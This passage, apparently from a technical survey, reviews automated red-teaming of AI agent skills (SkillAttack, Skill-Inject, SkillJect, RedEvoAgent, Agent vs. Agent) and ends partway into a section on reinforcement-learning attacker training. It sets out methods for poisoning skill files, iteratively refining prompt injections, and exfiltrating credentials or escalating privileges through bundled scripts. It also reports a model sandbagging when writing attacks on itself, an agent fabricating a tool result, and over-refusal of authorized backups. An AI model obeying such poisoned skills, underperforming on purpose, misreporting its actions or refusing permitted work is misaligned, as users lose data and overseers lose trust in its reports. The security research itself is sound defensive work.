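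The algorithm stops at the first successful attack on each skill, so its success rate is the share of skills it attacked successfully, regardless of how many vulnerabilities each has. A developer who wants to repair a skill also needs to know about the other vulnerabilities, and the published code has an option to continue through every attack surface.

### Results on poisoned and popular skills

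Duan and colleagues tested ten models in OpenClaw, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview did the auditing and judging. The algorithm allowed up to five attack surfaces per skill and five rounds per surface, for a maximum of 25 runs per skill.

The evaluation covered 171 skills. Of these, 71 came from the Skill-Inject benchmark and contained planted harmful instructions. The instructions are obviously malicious in 30 of them and "contextual" in the other 41, meaning that they could be legitimate in some settings. The remaining 100 skills were the most popular on ClawHub, left unmodified. For comparison, the evaluation also included Skill-Inject's original attacks and one openly malicious prompt per skill, written by GPT-5.4.

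The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the ten models. ASR here is the share of skills on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Skills | One openly malicious prompt | Skill-Inject's attack | SkillAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with obvious injections | 0.03–0.13 | 0.13–0.43 | 0.73–0.93 |
| 41 with contextual injections | 0.00–0.12 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.56–0.88 |
| 100 popular on ClawHub | 0.01–0.04 | not applicable | 0.09–0.26 |

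The highest success rates come from the 71 benchmark skills, which already contain an attack before SkillAttack adds a hostile user. Those rates are the least relevant to the paper's main question, whether a user can exploit a skill that nobody has tampered with. Only the ClawHub skills test this directly. On those skills, SkillAttack's success rate averages about 16% over the ten models, compared with 2% for the single malicious prompt. Part of that gap exists because SkillAttack could make up to 25 attempts, while the comparison made one.

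On the ClawHub skills, GLM-5 had the highest rate (0.26), followed by GPT-5.4 and Hunyuan 2.0 (both 0.23). MiniMax M2.5 (0.09) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.10) had the lowest. With 100 skills, a rate of 0.16 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the models in the middle are too close to rank. GPT-5.4 was about twice as vulnerable as the smaller GPT-5.4-nano (0.12). GPT-5.4 was also the attacker model, and since Duan and colleagues tried no other attacker, it's unclear whether that raised its rate.

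The kind of harm depended on the skills. Data exfiltration and malware together made up more than 70% of the successful attacks on the ClawHub skills, whereas manipulation accounted for over half of those on the contextual injections. Many popular skills handle data or run code, which gives an attacker ways to steal data or run malware.

Most successful attacks needed several rounds. Of the successes, 12.8% came in the first round, 11.6% in the second, 36.0% in the third, 28.8% in the fourth and 10.8% in the fifth. Duan and colleagues conclude that a one-round test would miss most of the vulnerabilities.

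The distribution is also evidence that later prompts were better than earlier ones. Suppose that revision did nothing and each attempt on a given skill had the same probability *p* of success. The first success would then come in round *r* with probability

*p*(1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1),

which falls as *r* grows. It still falls if *p* differs between skills, because the easy ones drop out early. But the share of first successes tripled between the second round and the third, which mere repetition would not produce.

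It's less clear that reading the trajectory caused the improvement, because the prompts may also have become more explicit each time. A control in which the attacker model rewrites its prompt without seeing the trajectory would separate the two explanations, but Duan and colleagues don't report one.

Another useful control would be an ordinary request from a well-meaning user. *No Attack Required* tests skills this way and looks for behaviour that violates their specifications. If a skill leaks data during normal use, a clever prompt that produces the same leak adds little to that finding.

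### The hard-coded credential

The paper's worked example is a popular ClawHub skill that posts job listings and monitors LinkedIn. One of its scripts contains an API credential, a secret string that gives access to an online service. The target agent ran on Doubao Seed 1.8. The planned attack path was to read the script, extract the credential, and send it to an outside address.

In the first round, the attacker model presented the task as a routine code review. The agent answered from general knowledge and opened no files. The feedback was that the planned file read was missing from the trajectory and that the attacker model should ask for it more explicitly.

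The second prompt told the agent to use its tools. The agent replied that it had found a credential, but the trajectory contained no tool calls and the run produced no files. The judge recognised that the agent had made up the result, so it recorded another failure. A judge that saw only the reply might have counted this as a success. The feedback this time was to make the file inspection the main task instead of a secondary one.

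In the third round, the attacker model added a step for opening the skill's folder and put the inspection first in the prompt. The agent then tried to read the scripts folder. Duan and colleagues report that this exposed the credential and the service's address. The judge recorded a successful attack.

Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent carried out or *attempted* the harmful operation. In this case the judge based its decision on attempted tool calls, and the paper does not report that the credential was sent to anyone outside. The example therefore shows the agent starting down the planned path but not completing it.

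An attacker also didn't need the agent, because the skill is public and anyone who downloads it can read the credential in the script. Its author should revoke the credential and remove it from the code, whatever the agent does. The case would matter more if a company kept the skill private but let outsiders talk to the agent, because they could then get a secret they couldn't read directly.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found hard-coded secrets in 34 skills on ClawHub. Credentials can also leak while a skill runs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found credential leaks in 520 (3.1%) of the 17,022 skills it examined from another marketplace, SkillsMP. The most common cause was a script that prints a credential while logging its progress. The harness adds that output to the agent's context, where a later prompt can retrieve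 the credential. The credential may belong to the person running the skill, in which case the skill's public files wouldn't contain it.

How often this happens is uncertain. Li and colleagues searched all 48,682 ClawHub skills for the same fault and confirmed only 22 cases by hand. They counted a case only if a real secret reached the output, and excluded masked values and variable names. The difference in marketplaces may also affect the count. In practice, a tester can plant a fake credential and check whether the agent reveals it.

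### Who should diagnose a failed attack

SkillAttack uses separate model calls to study the trajectory and write the next prompt. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tests other ways of dividing this work. After an attack fails, either a separate critic reads a record of the run or the target agent explains the failure in the same session. Either a separate attacker or the target agent then writes the next attempt. Within each comparison, the same underlying model plays every part.

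The tasks come from the benchmark that accompanies DTap and cover telecoms, workflow management, customer records and coding. The benchmark's judges inspect the final state of the environment, so an attempted tool call alone doesn't count as a success.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Share of tasks in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | Separate attacker | 57.3% |
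| Target agent | Separate attacker | 63.2% |
| Target agent | Target agent | 46.2% |

The target agent was the better critic, probably because its session still contained details that a record leaves out. When Kang and colleagues removed the model's reasoning from the session before asking for an explanation, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. The advantage of self-criticism was larger for indirect injections (7.4 points) than for direct requests (2.9 points), which fits this explanation, since an indirect attack can fail in more places.

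Asking the target to write the next attack lowered the success rate, partly because the target's refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks. But GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK refused only 3.6% of the time when it wrote its own attacks, and the success rate of direct attacks on it still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The attacks it proposed were weaker than its own diagnosis should have allowed. Kang and colleagues call this sandbagging, a term for deliberate underperformance, although they make no claim about the model's intent.

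A company testing its own agent can easily use this arrangement, and a hostile user could also ask the agent in the same chat why it declined. An outsider, such as a supplier who plants text in an invoice, can't ask because they have no session with the agent. The 63.2% therefore measures what a cooperative test can find and overstates what such an outsider could achieve. The main results come from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a smaller run on GPT-5.5 gave the same ordering.

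### Generating tasks for a given set of tools

SkillAttack needs a skill to audit, whereas *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's tools. It uses two components built at Amazon. AgentHarm-Gen writes the tests, and Red-Agent-Reflect tries to make the target agent carry them out.

AgentHarm-Gen uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 to convert descriptions of an application's functions into simulated tools. It then generates harmful tasks that require those tools and writes a grading function for each task. The function checks that the agent called every required tool in the right order. A language model also judges from the agent's final reply whether the agent completed the task. AgentHarm-Gen produced 174 tools for services such as email, payments and shopping, and 71 tasks that need an average of 5.75 tool calls each.

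Red-Agent-Reflect runs on DeepSeek R1. It begins with a simple prompt and a more detailed one, then reflects on each attempt before writing another. It keeps the parts of the prompt that led to correct tool calls and repairs the parts that led to missing or faulty ones. It stops when the score exceeds 0.95 or the attempts run out, and returns the best attempt. SkillAttack's judge gives only success or failure, so information about partial progress has to come from the description of where the agent left the path.

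Kulkarni and colleagues ran the main experiments with two reflections, on the 71 new tasks and 44 from AgentHarm, an established benchmark of harmful requests to agents.

| Target model | AgentHarm, fixed prompts | AgentHarm, refined | New tasks, first prompt | New tasks, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
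| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

These numbers are average harm scores, which include partial credit, so the 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't mean that 86% of the attacks succeeded, although the paper's abstract presents it as 86% success. The AgentHarm comparison is otherwise fair, because its baseline takes the best of four fixed wordings and Red-Agent-Reflect also gets four attempts.

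The successful prompts divided a harmful task into specific steps that each looked harmless, and they named the tool for each step. This probably helps an attack get past the target model's refusals, which fell sharply on every target. But the attacker model also receives the grading criteria when it reflects, and a prompt that lists the required tools in the required order will score better on those checks for that reason alone. An outside attacker wouldn't have that list.

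This may also explain why the improvement came early. Against GPT-4o on AgentHarm, the first reflection raised the score by 0.29 and the second by 0.08. In a longer run of six reflections, the sixth added 0.01. SkillAttack, which has no such answer key, found relatively little in its second round.

The attacker model made a large difference. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced DeepSeek R1 with the smaller Qwen 2.5 72B, the score against GPT-4o dropped from 0.83 to 0.60. AgentHarm's four fixed, human-written prompts had already scored 0.62, so refinement by the weaker model gained nothing over them. Kulkarni and colleagues still take the result as a sign that smaller models can do effective red-teaming.

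Red-Agent-Reflect mostly tests whether an agent refuses to help with fraud, harassment, cybercrime and similar tasks. It doesn't test whether the agent exceeds the authority of the person asking. To test this, a company could adapt AgentHarm-Gen to generate tasks that only some employees are authorized to request. The target models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current agents behave.

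### Keeping a record of what worked

SkillAttack and Red-Agent-Reflect start afresh with every case, while RedEvoAgent carries lessons from one case to the next in a Markdown file that Zhang and colleagues call an attack skill. This file is part of the attacker model's system prompt, so the attacker is itself an agent with a skill.

The attacker chooses among seven jailbreak tools, programs that rewrite a request to get it past a model's refusals. Six come from earlier work and use methods such as role-play, templates and automated search for character strings. Zhang and colleagues added the seventh, which has a language model rephrase a failed prompt without changing its intent. At each of up to 20 steps, the attacker either applies a tool to the prompt or sends the prompt to the target agent.

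The document develops as follows.

1. RedEvoAgent tries each tool on its own on a set of training cases and ranks the tools by average score.
2. It runs the attacker on the same cases and stores the trajectories. Each success counts in favour of the tool that the attacker used immediately before it. Without this rule, a tool that the attacker likes to use would appear in many successful trajectories and get credit for successes that another tool produced.
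3. A stronger model reads the trajectories in batches, proposes lessons, and makes a limited number of edits to the document.
4. RedEvoAgent tests the edited document on separate validation cases and keeps it only if the score improves.

If *r*ₓ(*s*) is the score on case *x* with document *s*, the average over a set of cases *D* is

*J*(*s*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *r*ₓ(*s*), summed over the cases *x* in *D*,

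and a new document *s*′ replaces *s* only if *J*(*s*′) > *J*(*s*) on the validation cases. RedEvoAgent makes up to four such revisions, then measures the final document on test cases that played no part in writing it.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to attack three models from 2026 (MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B) running in Claude Code and Codex. Of the results in Claude Code, the table shows the share of cases in which the attack succeeded on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another benchmark of attacks on agents, and the average harm score on AgentHarm, as a percentage.

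| Attacker | MiniMax-M2.5 on ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None, original request only | 72.5 | 47.7 |
| Attacker without a document | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| Attacker with general human advice | 78.3 | 40.5 |
| Attacker with RedEvoAgent's document | 93.2 | 74.3 |

An attacker with only tools and repeated attempts did little better than the original request on ASB, and did worse on AgentHarm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several of the tools make a request look more suspicious to a modern agent. The document listed which tools to avoid, and on ASB it reduced the average number of tool uses per case from 3.0 to 1.8. The ranking from step 1 seems to be the document's most valuable part, since without it ASR on ASB fell to 76.9%, about the same as with no document.

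A better attacker model can provide much of the same benefit as the document. With no document, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 89.7% on the ASB cases where GPT-4o mini had scored 77.5%. Adding the document that RedEvoAgent had developed with GPT-4o mini raised Qwen3-8B to 95.3%, a much smaller gain. The lessons carry over between harnesses. The document developed in Claude Code scored 90.5% in Codex, close to the 92.8% scored by a document developed in Codex itself.

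The validation step can fail when it has few cases. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, which had only 20 validation cases, the fourth revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, but the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. The revised document favoured two tools that happened to suit the validation cases. The paper's main results use that revision, which scored slightly below an older method, MAJIC, at 22.6.

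Other projects store experience for attacks that come through content rather than from the user. PIMiner (*Agent Against Agent*, 2026) accumulates knowledge from earlier prompt injections so that a search-based attacker can approach the performance of one trained by reinforcement learning. Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026) argue in *Agent Hacks Agent* that a collection of successful attacks shows where an agent fails but not the conditions that made the failure possible. Their system tries to state those conditions as claims that further experiments can refute. One such claim might be that the office assistant sends out any file contents that a currency conversion seems to need. A tester could recheck that claim after every model update, even if the prompt that first revealed the problem no longer worked.

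## Testing agents with poisoned skill files

SkillAttack varies the user's prompt without changing the skill. A malicious skill author instead puts the attack in the skill, and the user makes an ordinary request.

A poisoned skill file is harder to defend against than an injection in an email. A skill consists of instructions, so a defence that ignores instructions found in data doesn't apply. The agent has to judge each instruction by what it does and whether someone with the authority to allow it has done so.

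### Skill-Inject

Schmotz and three colleagues released the Skill-Inject benchmark in February 2026. They added harmful instructions to 23 skills and combined these injections with ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, to make 202 injection-task pairs. The agent does each task in an isolated container that holds only the necessary files. A judge model then reads the agent's output, the files and a log of shell commands. It separately checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it carried out the injected instruction.

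Obvious injections would be harmful anywhere. Some delete the whole file system, encrypt the user's files for ransom or send phishing emails to every contact. Contextual injections ask for actions that some workplaces want, such as uploading files to a backup server. *Surviving the Router* (2026) reuses Skill-Inject's harm categories and lists eight, the same eight that SkillAttack uses, so Skill-Inject doesn't report a success rate for privilege escalation either.

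### When a backup is a leak

Suppose the invoice skill contains a step that uploads the ledger to a backup server after every change. If the company runs the server and wants the backups, the assistant should upload the ledger. If the server belongs to a stranger, the same step is data exfiltration. Write *F* for the set of transfers the company permits, each one a pair of data and destination. The upload is a leak exactly when

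(ledger, server) ∉ *F*.

The skill file can't prove that the server is approved, because an attacker can write that claim as easily as an honest author can. The agent needs evidence from someone with more authority than the skill's author.

Skill-Inject supplies that evidence as a written policy and runs the contextual injections under three conditions. One has no policy. Another has a policy that approves the backup server by name and calls for the upload. The third has a policy that forbids transfers to unapproved destinations or without proper logging but doesn't mention the backup server, so the agent has to notice that nobody has approved it. Each of the other contextual injections has its own pair of policies.

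Whether an agent should perform the upload depends on the policy. An agent that uploads when the policy forbids it has failed a security test. If the policy authorizes the upload, an agent that refuses has failed to do its job, so the team reports an "injection execution rate" for that condition instead of an attack success rate. With no policy, the right behaviour is debatable. The team thinks an agent should be cautious, but worries that penalising every upload would reward agents for refusing too much.

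The table shows the share of contextual injections that each agent carried out when the attacker added text only to the body of the skill file. The models date from 2025, and each ran in its developer's harness. The last column is the "authorized" rate minus the "forbidden" rate.

| Model | No policy | Authorized | Forbidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | 20.8 |
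| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 |
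| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 25.9 |

An agent that applied the policies perfectly would carry out 100% of authorized actions and 0% of forbidden ones, a difference of 100 points. No model reached a difference of 30 points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried out almost half of the forbidden actions, while Opus 4.5 refused nearly everything, including actions the policy had asked for. A ranking by ASR alone would put Opus 4.5 near the top, because refusing to make backups also prevents leaks through them.

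Opus 4.5 seems to have treated the authorization as part of the attack. In one run it finished the user's task, refused to run the backup script, and described the policy as malicious text made to look official. Several other framings did not reliably fix this, and the team admits that it hadn't optimised the policies to look innocuous. The "authorized" column therefore partly measures whether a model believes the policy is genuine. A company that writes its rules into the assistant's configuration from the start might get better results.

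Comparisons between developers also need care because Claude Code and Gemini CLI received the policy in the system prompt, while Codex received it in a project file that it reads at startup. Some agents also have low attack success rates because they are less capable. Haiku 4.5 completed only about two-thirds of the users' tasks. GPT-4, an older model the team also tried, couldn't fit many of the skill files into its context, so it missed both the attack and the legitimate instructions.

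All of these figures come from the paper's tables, because its text gives different numbers. In the text, the rate without a policy ranges from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and most models exceed 50%. The table lists 8.6% and 67.6% for those two models, and only four of the eleven models exceed 50%. The abstract's widely repeated "up to 80%" is also higher than every single-run rate in the tables except the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash carried out actions that the policy had authorized.

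The model may misapply a policy written in the system prompt. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that makes the decision in software instead. It loads a list of declared capabilities for each clean skill, then checks the agent's actions against that list as they happen. Across three agents, this lowered the ASR of contextual injections from 35.3% to 20.7%. A likely reason for the remaining 20.7% is that the lists are too coarse. The invoice skill needs web access to look up exchange rates, so a list that simply permits web access would also permit the upload.

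False evidence of authorization can come from another skill, too. *APEX* (2026) tests a defence on Skill-Inject and SCR-bench, a benchmark where harm arises from a combination of skills. In 116 SCR-bench cases, one skill returns advisory information and the agent treats it as permission for a later action. In another 401, a skill's security assessment makes a harmful installation seem legitimate. If the office assistant had a skill that rated suppliers, a good rating might lead it to send a supplier the ledger, even though nobody with authority over the ledger had approved this.

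### Obvious harm, scripts and descriptions

An agent should always refuse the obvious injections, so they need no policy. In single runs, the eight models tested carried out between 35.8% (Haiku 4.5) and 75.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of 82 such injections. Repeated attempts raised these rates.

Oddly, seven of the eight carried out a larger share of the obvious injections than of the contextual ones. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 61.0% of the obvious injections, compared with 32.4% of the contextual ones without a policy. "Obvious" describes the harm, but an agent that reads only the skill file may miss it because some of these injections keep the harmful code in a script. This explains at most part of the difference, since 29 of the 36 scenarios in the subset that *APEX* uses put the harmful instruction in the body of the file.

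The rates also vary a lot between studies. SkillAttack (Duan et al.) reran 30 of the obvious injections in OpenClaw as a comparison, and none of the ten models tested, including Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 43%. The harness, the selection of cases and the judge all differed, so a rate from Skill-Inject describes one setup more than it describes the model.

Skill-Inject also compares three levels of attacker control. The attacker can edit the body of the skill file, edit the body and add a script, or edit the body and one sentence of the description.

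Attacks that used a script succeeded more often. Contextual injections succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% without one, and obvious injections succeeded 62.8% of the time with a script and 53.7% without. The paper's text gives an average increase of over 30 percentage points, but its table shows increases of 18 and 9. Agents often ran a script without reading it first.

The team measured the effect of controlling the description on GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

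| Policy | Attacker edits the body only | Attacker also edits the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action authorized | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |

A policy that forbade the action lowered the rate by about 21 points when the attacker controlled only the body of the skill file. When the attacker also controlled the description, the rate rose by almost 18 points, which cancelled most of the policy's benefit. The attacker's sentence was now in the system prompt, close to the company's policy, and the model had to resolve the conflict between them. A company that installs an outside skill should therefore review its description as carefully as its scripts.

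### Asking a model to screen skills

Screening could stop a poisoned skill before anyone installs it. The team gave seven models the skill file and any scripts, and asked each to answer only yes or no on whether it would recommend the skill.

| Screening model | Clean skills recommended | Poisoned skills recommended | Poisoned skills recommended when a policy authorizes the added action |
|---|---|---|---|
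| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 10.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1% | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1% | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5% | 35.3% | 67.6% |

The first two columns look encouraging, but the last shows that the strictest screeners were mostly detecting suspicious instructions without considering whether the company had authorized them. Opus 4.5 rejected every skill in that condition. Screening is even harder for a marketplace, which screens each skill once for all its users and cannot know which servers each user has approved.

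Even Opus 4.5's small error rate on clean skills would produce thousands of false rejections in a large marketplace. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues found by running suspicious ones, then out of 100,000 skills Opus 4.5 would reject about 153 of the 160 malicious ones and about 2,900 harmless ones. Only about one rejection in twenty would be right, and someone would have to check them all. *SkillScreen* (2026) likewise sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. Its detector reads only the skill's Markdown text, so harmful behaviour that exists only in a bundled script needs a separate analysis.

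### SkillJect automates the editing

Skill-Inject's injections are handwritten and stay the same whatever the agent does. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model that edits the skill and learns from each failure. An attack agent edits the skill, a target agent performs a task with it, and an evaluator reads the trajectory.

A clean skill is a pair *S* = (*d*, *A*), where *d* is the skill file and *A* the scripts and other resources in the folder. The attack agent works in a loop towards a chosen harmful behaviour *B*, such as privilege escalation.

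1. SkillJect adds a script that carries out *B*, giving a new set of resources *A*′. The attack agent analyses the script and produces a summary *m* of what it does.
2. The attack agent edits *d* to get the target agent to run the script.
3. The target agent performs an ordinary task with the edited skill and produces a trajectory τ.
4. The evaluator records a success if τ shows the target agent running the added script. Otherwise it classifies the failure, for example as a refusal or as an instruction that the agent ignored, and quotes evidence from the trajectory.
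5. The attack agent revises the skill file using everything the evaluator has reported so far.

If *H*ₖ₋₁ is the record of feedback after *k* − 1 rounds, the next version of the skill file is

*d*ₖ = *G*(*d*, *m*, *B* | *H*ₖ₋₁),

where *G* is the model that does the writing. The scripts in *A*′ never change. If a later version succeeds where an earlier one failed, the difference has to come from the revised text or from the target agent's own randomness, not from a more powerful script.

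SkillJect's attack agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several years older than the ones it attacked. Red-Agent-Reflect did much worse with a weaker attacker model, but its attacker had to plan a sequence of tool calls, while SkillJect's only has to edit documentation for a script that already exists.

### Information disclosure and privilege escalation

Jia and colleagues took 100 skills from ClawHub and wrote a task for each. They tested four behaviours, two of which correspond to the failures in the office tests. In information disclosure, the script tries to send environment variables or local files to the attacker's server. In privilege escalation, it tries to change system settings or file permissions to gain more access. This is the operating-system sense of the term, so the results don't cover the confused deputy. The other two behaviours are unauthorized writing and backdoor injection.

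The main tests used Claude Code with four models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of tasks in which the agent ran the added script. The last two columns show results for skills that SkillJect refined against GLM-4.7 and then tried unchanged on the other models.

| Target model | Information disclosure | Privilege escalation | Information disclosure, reused skill | Privilege escalation, reused skill |
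|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 98% | 95% | not applicable | not applicable |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 95% | 95% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 79% | 45% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 55% | 17% | 38% |

Across all four models, the ASR averaged 78.8% for information disclosure and 81.0% for privilege escalation. Results in OpenClaw were nearly the same, with an average ASR of 80.5% over the four behaviours, compared with 80.7% in Claude Code.

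Newer models varied more. On 30 skills chosen at random from the 100, the average over the four behaviours was 95.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 92.4% for GLM-5.1, but 28.7% for GPT-5.4 and 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

An 81.0% ASR for privilege escalation means that agents ran a script meant to gain higher privileges in 81.0% of tasks, not that they gained them. Whether the script would have worked depends on the account's permissions, the sandbox, the network and any approval prompts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Running the attacker's code is already a serious failure, but to measure how often exfiltration or escalation succeeds, a tester also has to check the server's log or the system's permissions.

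Information disclosure seems easier for a careful agent to recognise than privilege escalation. Sonnet 4.6 ran 34% of the information disclosure scripts, compared with 55% of the privilege escalation scripts. Jia and colleagues also tried defending GLM-4.7 by adding an instruction to read every script before running it and refuse if it looked harmful. The attack success rate fell from 98% to 10% for information disclosure, but only from 95% to 66% for privilege escalation. Code that sends passwords to an outside server is probably hard to mistake for legitimate code, whereas ordinary setup scripts often change permissions and settings.

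### What the automation adds

Jia and colleagues compare SkillJect with two baselines. One writes harmful commands directly into the skill file, with no added script, and scored 0.0% on every model. But they count an attack as successful only if the agent runs an added script, so this baseline couldn't have succeeded unless they scored it by a different rule. In Skill-Inject, hand-written attacks with no script worked more than half the time.

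The other baseline is Skill-Inject. Jia and colleagues kept the skills and scripts from its obvious injections and used SkillJect to rewrite only the skill file. The average ASR over the four models rose from 32.3% to 69.1%, and the ASR on Sonnet 4.6 rose from 26.7% to 48.9%. The scripts were identical, so the gain can't come from better malicious code. Some of it may come from extra attempts, since SkillJect revises a failed attack and Skill-Inject's hand-written text is fixed.

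On GLM-4.7, the script ran in 83% of information disclosure tasks and 73% of privilege escalation tasks after a single draft without the evaluator's feedback, compared with 98% and 95% after the full loop. Revision helped more with privilege escalation, though the first draft was already effective in both categories. The loop gained less against Sonnet 4.6, which was still the most resistant of the four models after five rounds.

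SkillJect normally refines a skill on the same task that it later uses to measure success. A real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so Jia and colleagues tested each skill they had refined on GLM-4.7 with 20 other requests it could handle. The attack success rate dropped from 98% to 72% for information disclosure and from 95% to 77% for privilege escalation. The lower rates are better estimates for an attacker who publishes a skill and waits for people to use it. In Skill-Inject, changing the user's task made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because nobody had tuned the injections to one task.

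An attacker also may not know which model the user runs, and the ASR on Sonnet 4.6 was only 17% and 38% when the skill came from GLM-4.7. Jia and colleagues didn't test a new task and a new model together, though many published skills would face both. However, an attacker can rent the popular models and refine a separate version of the skill against each.

Four skill scanners caught between 53.1% and 65.0% of the skills that SkillJect had poisoned. Jia and colleagues call this "accuracy", but every skill in the test was poisoned, so the figures don't measure false alarms. The results may be worse than they look. Yang and colleagues found that one marketplace scanner reported serious problems in half of all ClawHub skills, and a scanner that flagged half of all skills at random would catch about half of the poisoned ones.

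### The skill has to be installed and selected

SkillJect's success rates start at a late point in the attack. The chance of harm from a poisoned skill, for a user with a relevant task, is the product of four probabilities:

P(installed) × P(selected | installed) × P(script runs | selected) × P(harm | script runs).

SkillJect estimates only the third. Jia and colleagues assume that the user has installed the poisoned skill and that the agent has selected it. They don't study how an attacker might force that selection. If an agent with several similar skills chose the poisoned one for a tenth of the relevant tasks, an 81% ASR would mean that the script ran in about 8% of them.

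*Surviving the Router* tests the second factor. It starts from a benchmark of 75 tasks, 51 of which need more than one skill, and makes each poisoned skill compete for selection with 2,000 benign ones. It compares a baseline, SkillJect, with an attack method that optimises the poisoned skill for both selection and execution.

Installing a skill raises the same question of authorization as the backup server. In AutoRedClaw, the framework that generates attacks on OpenClaw, an installation test succeeds once the malicious package is in the agent's skills folder, even if the agent never uses it. Li and colleagues built two kinds of test case. In the first, the user asks for a result or a review of a package but doesn't authorize any installation, and the agent can do the job without installing the package. In the second, the user authorizes one particular benign skill, and a malicious skill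 with the same legitimate function is also available. An agent that installs the malicious skill exceeds its authority, even though the user asked for a skill of that kind.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the agent never loaded the attack. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of attacks at different stages of a skill's use. Many of its attacks appeared to fail because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, not because it resisted. If the office assistant enters an invoice without opening the altered part of its skill, the tester should record that separately from a refusal, because the next invoice, perhaps one in a foreign currency, might lead it to open the file.

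## Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning

SkillAttack, SkillJect and RedEvoAgent give the attacker model feedback or lessons to read but don't change its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights after each batch of attacks, so that attacks like the successful ones become more likely and attacks like the failures less likely.

A trained attacker model starts each new case with tactics learned from thousands of earlier attacks. But training requires running all those attacks against a target, and it can produce a model that relies on a single tactic.

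### Scoring one round

In self-play, the model under attack, called the defender, learns at the same time as the attacker. Suppose an attacker model plays the supplier in the office exfiltration test, and the assistant is the defender. Let *V* = 1 if the attack is valid, meaning that it changes only the remarks field of the PDF. Let *G* = 1 if the payroll's secret string reaches the fake web service, and *U* = 1 if the assistant finishes entering the invoice. Each is otherwise 0. A simplified pair of rewards is

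*R*(attacker) = *V* × *G*,

*R*(defender) = (1 − *G*) × *U*, scored only when *V* = 1.

The attacker model now writes eight attacks on the same invoice.

| Outcome | Attacks | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, because the attack also changed the invoice total | 1 | 0 | none |
| The string leaks | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No leak, and the assistant enters the invoice | 4 | 0 | 1 |
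| No leak, but the assistant refuses to process the invoice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither side scores in the last row. If the defender's reward left out *U*, the assistant could get full marks by refusing every invoice.

The training program then has to turn these rewards into changes to the weights. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attack with the others in its group. If attack *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, and the group has mean *r̄* and standard deviation σ, the attack's "advantage" is

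*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ.

Here *r̄* = 2/8 = 0.25 and σ ≈ 0.43, so the two successes each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six other attacks each get −0.58. The program makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the model. If six of the eight attacks had worked, each success would have received only +0.58. If all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the attacker would have learned nothing from the round.

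The defender's update makes runs like the four in the third row more likely. As the assistant gets better at ignoring the two attacks that worked, those attacks stop earning reward, and the attacker model has to find others.

### GPT-Red's training loop

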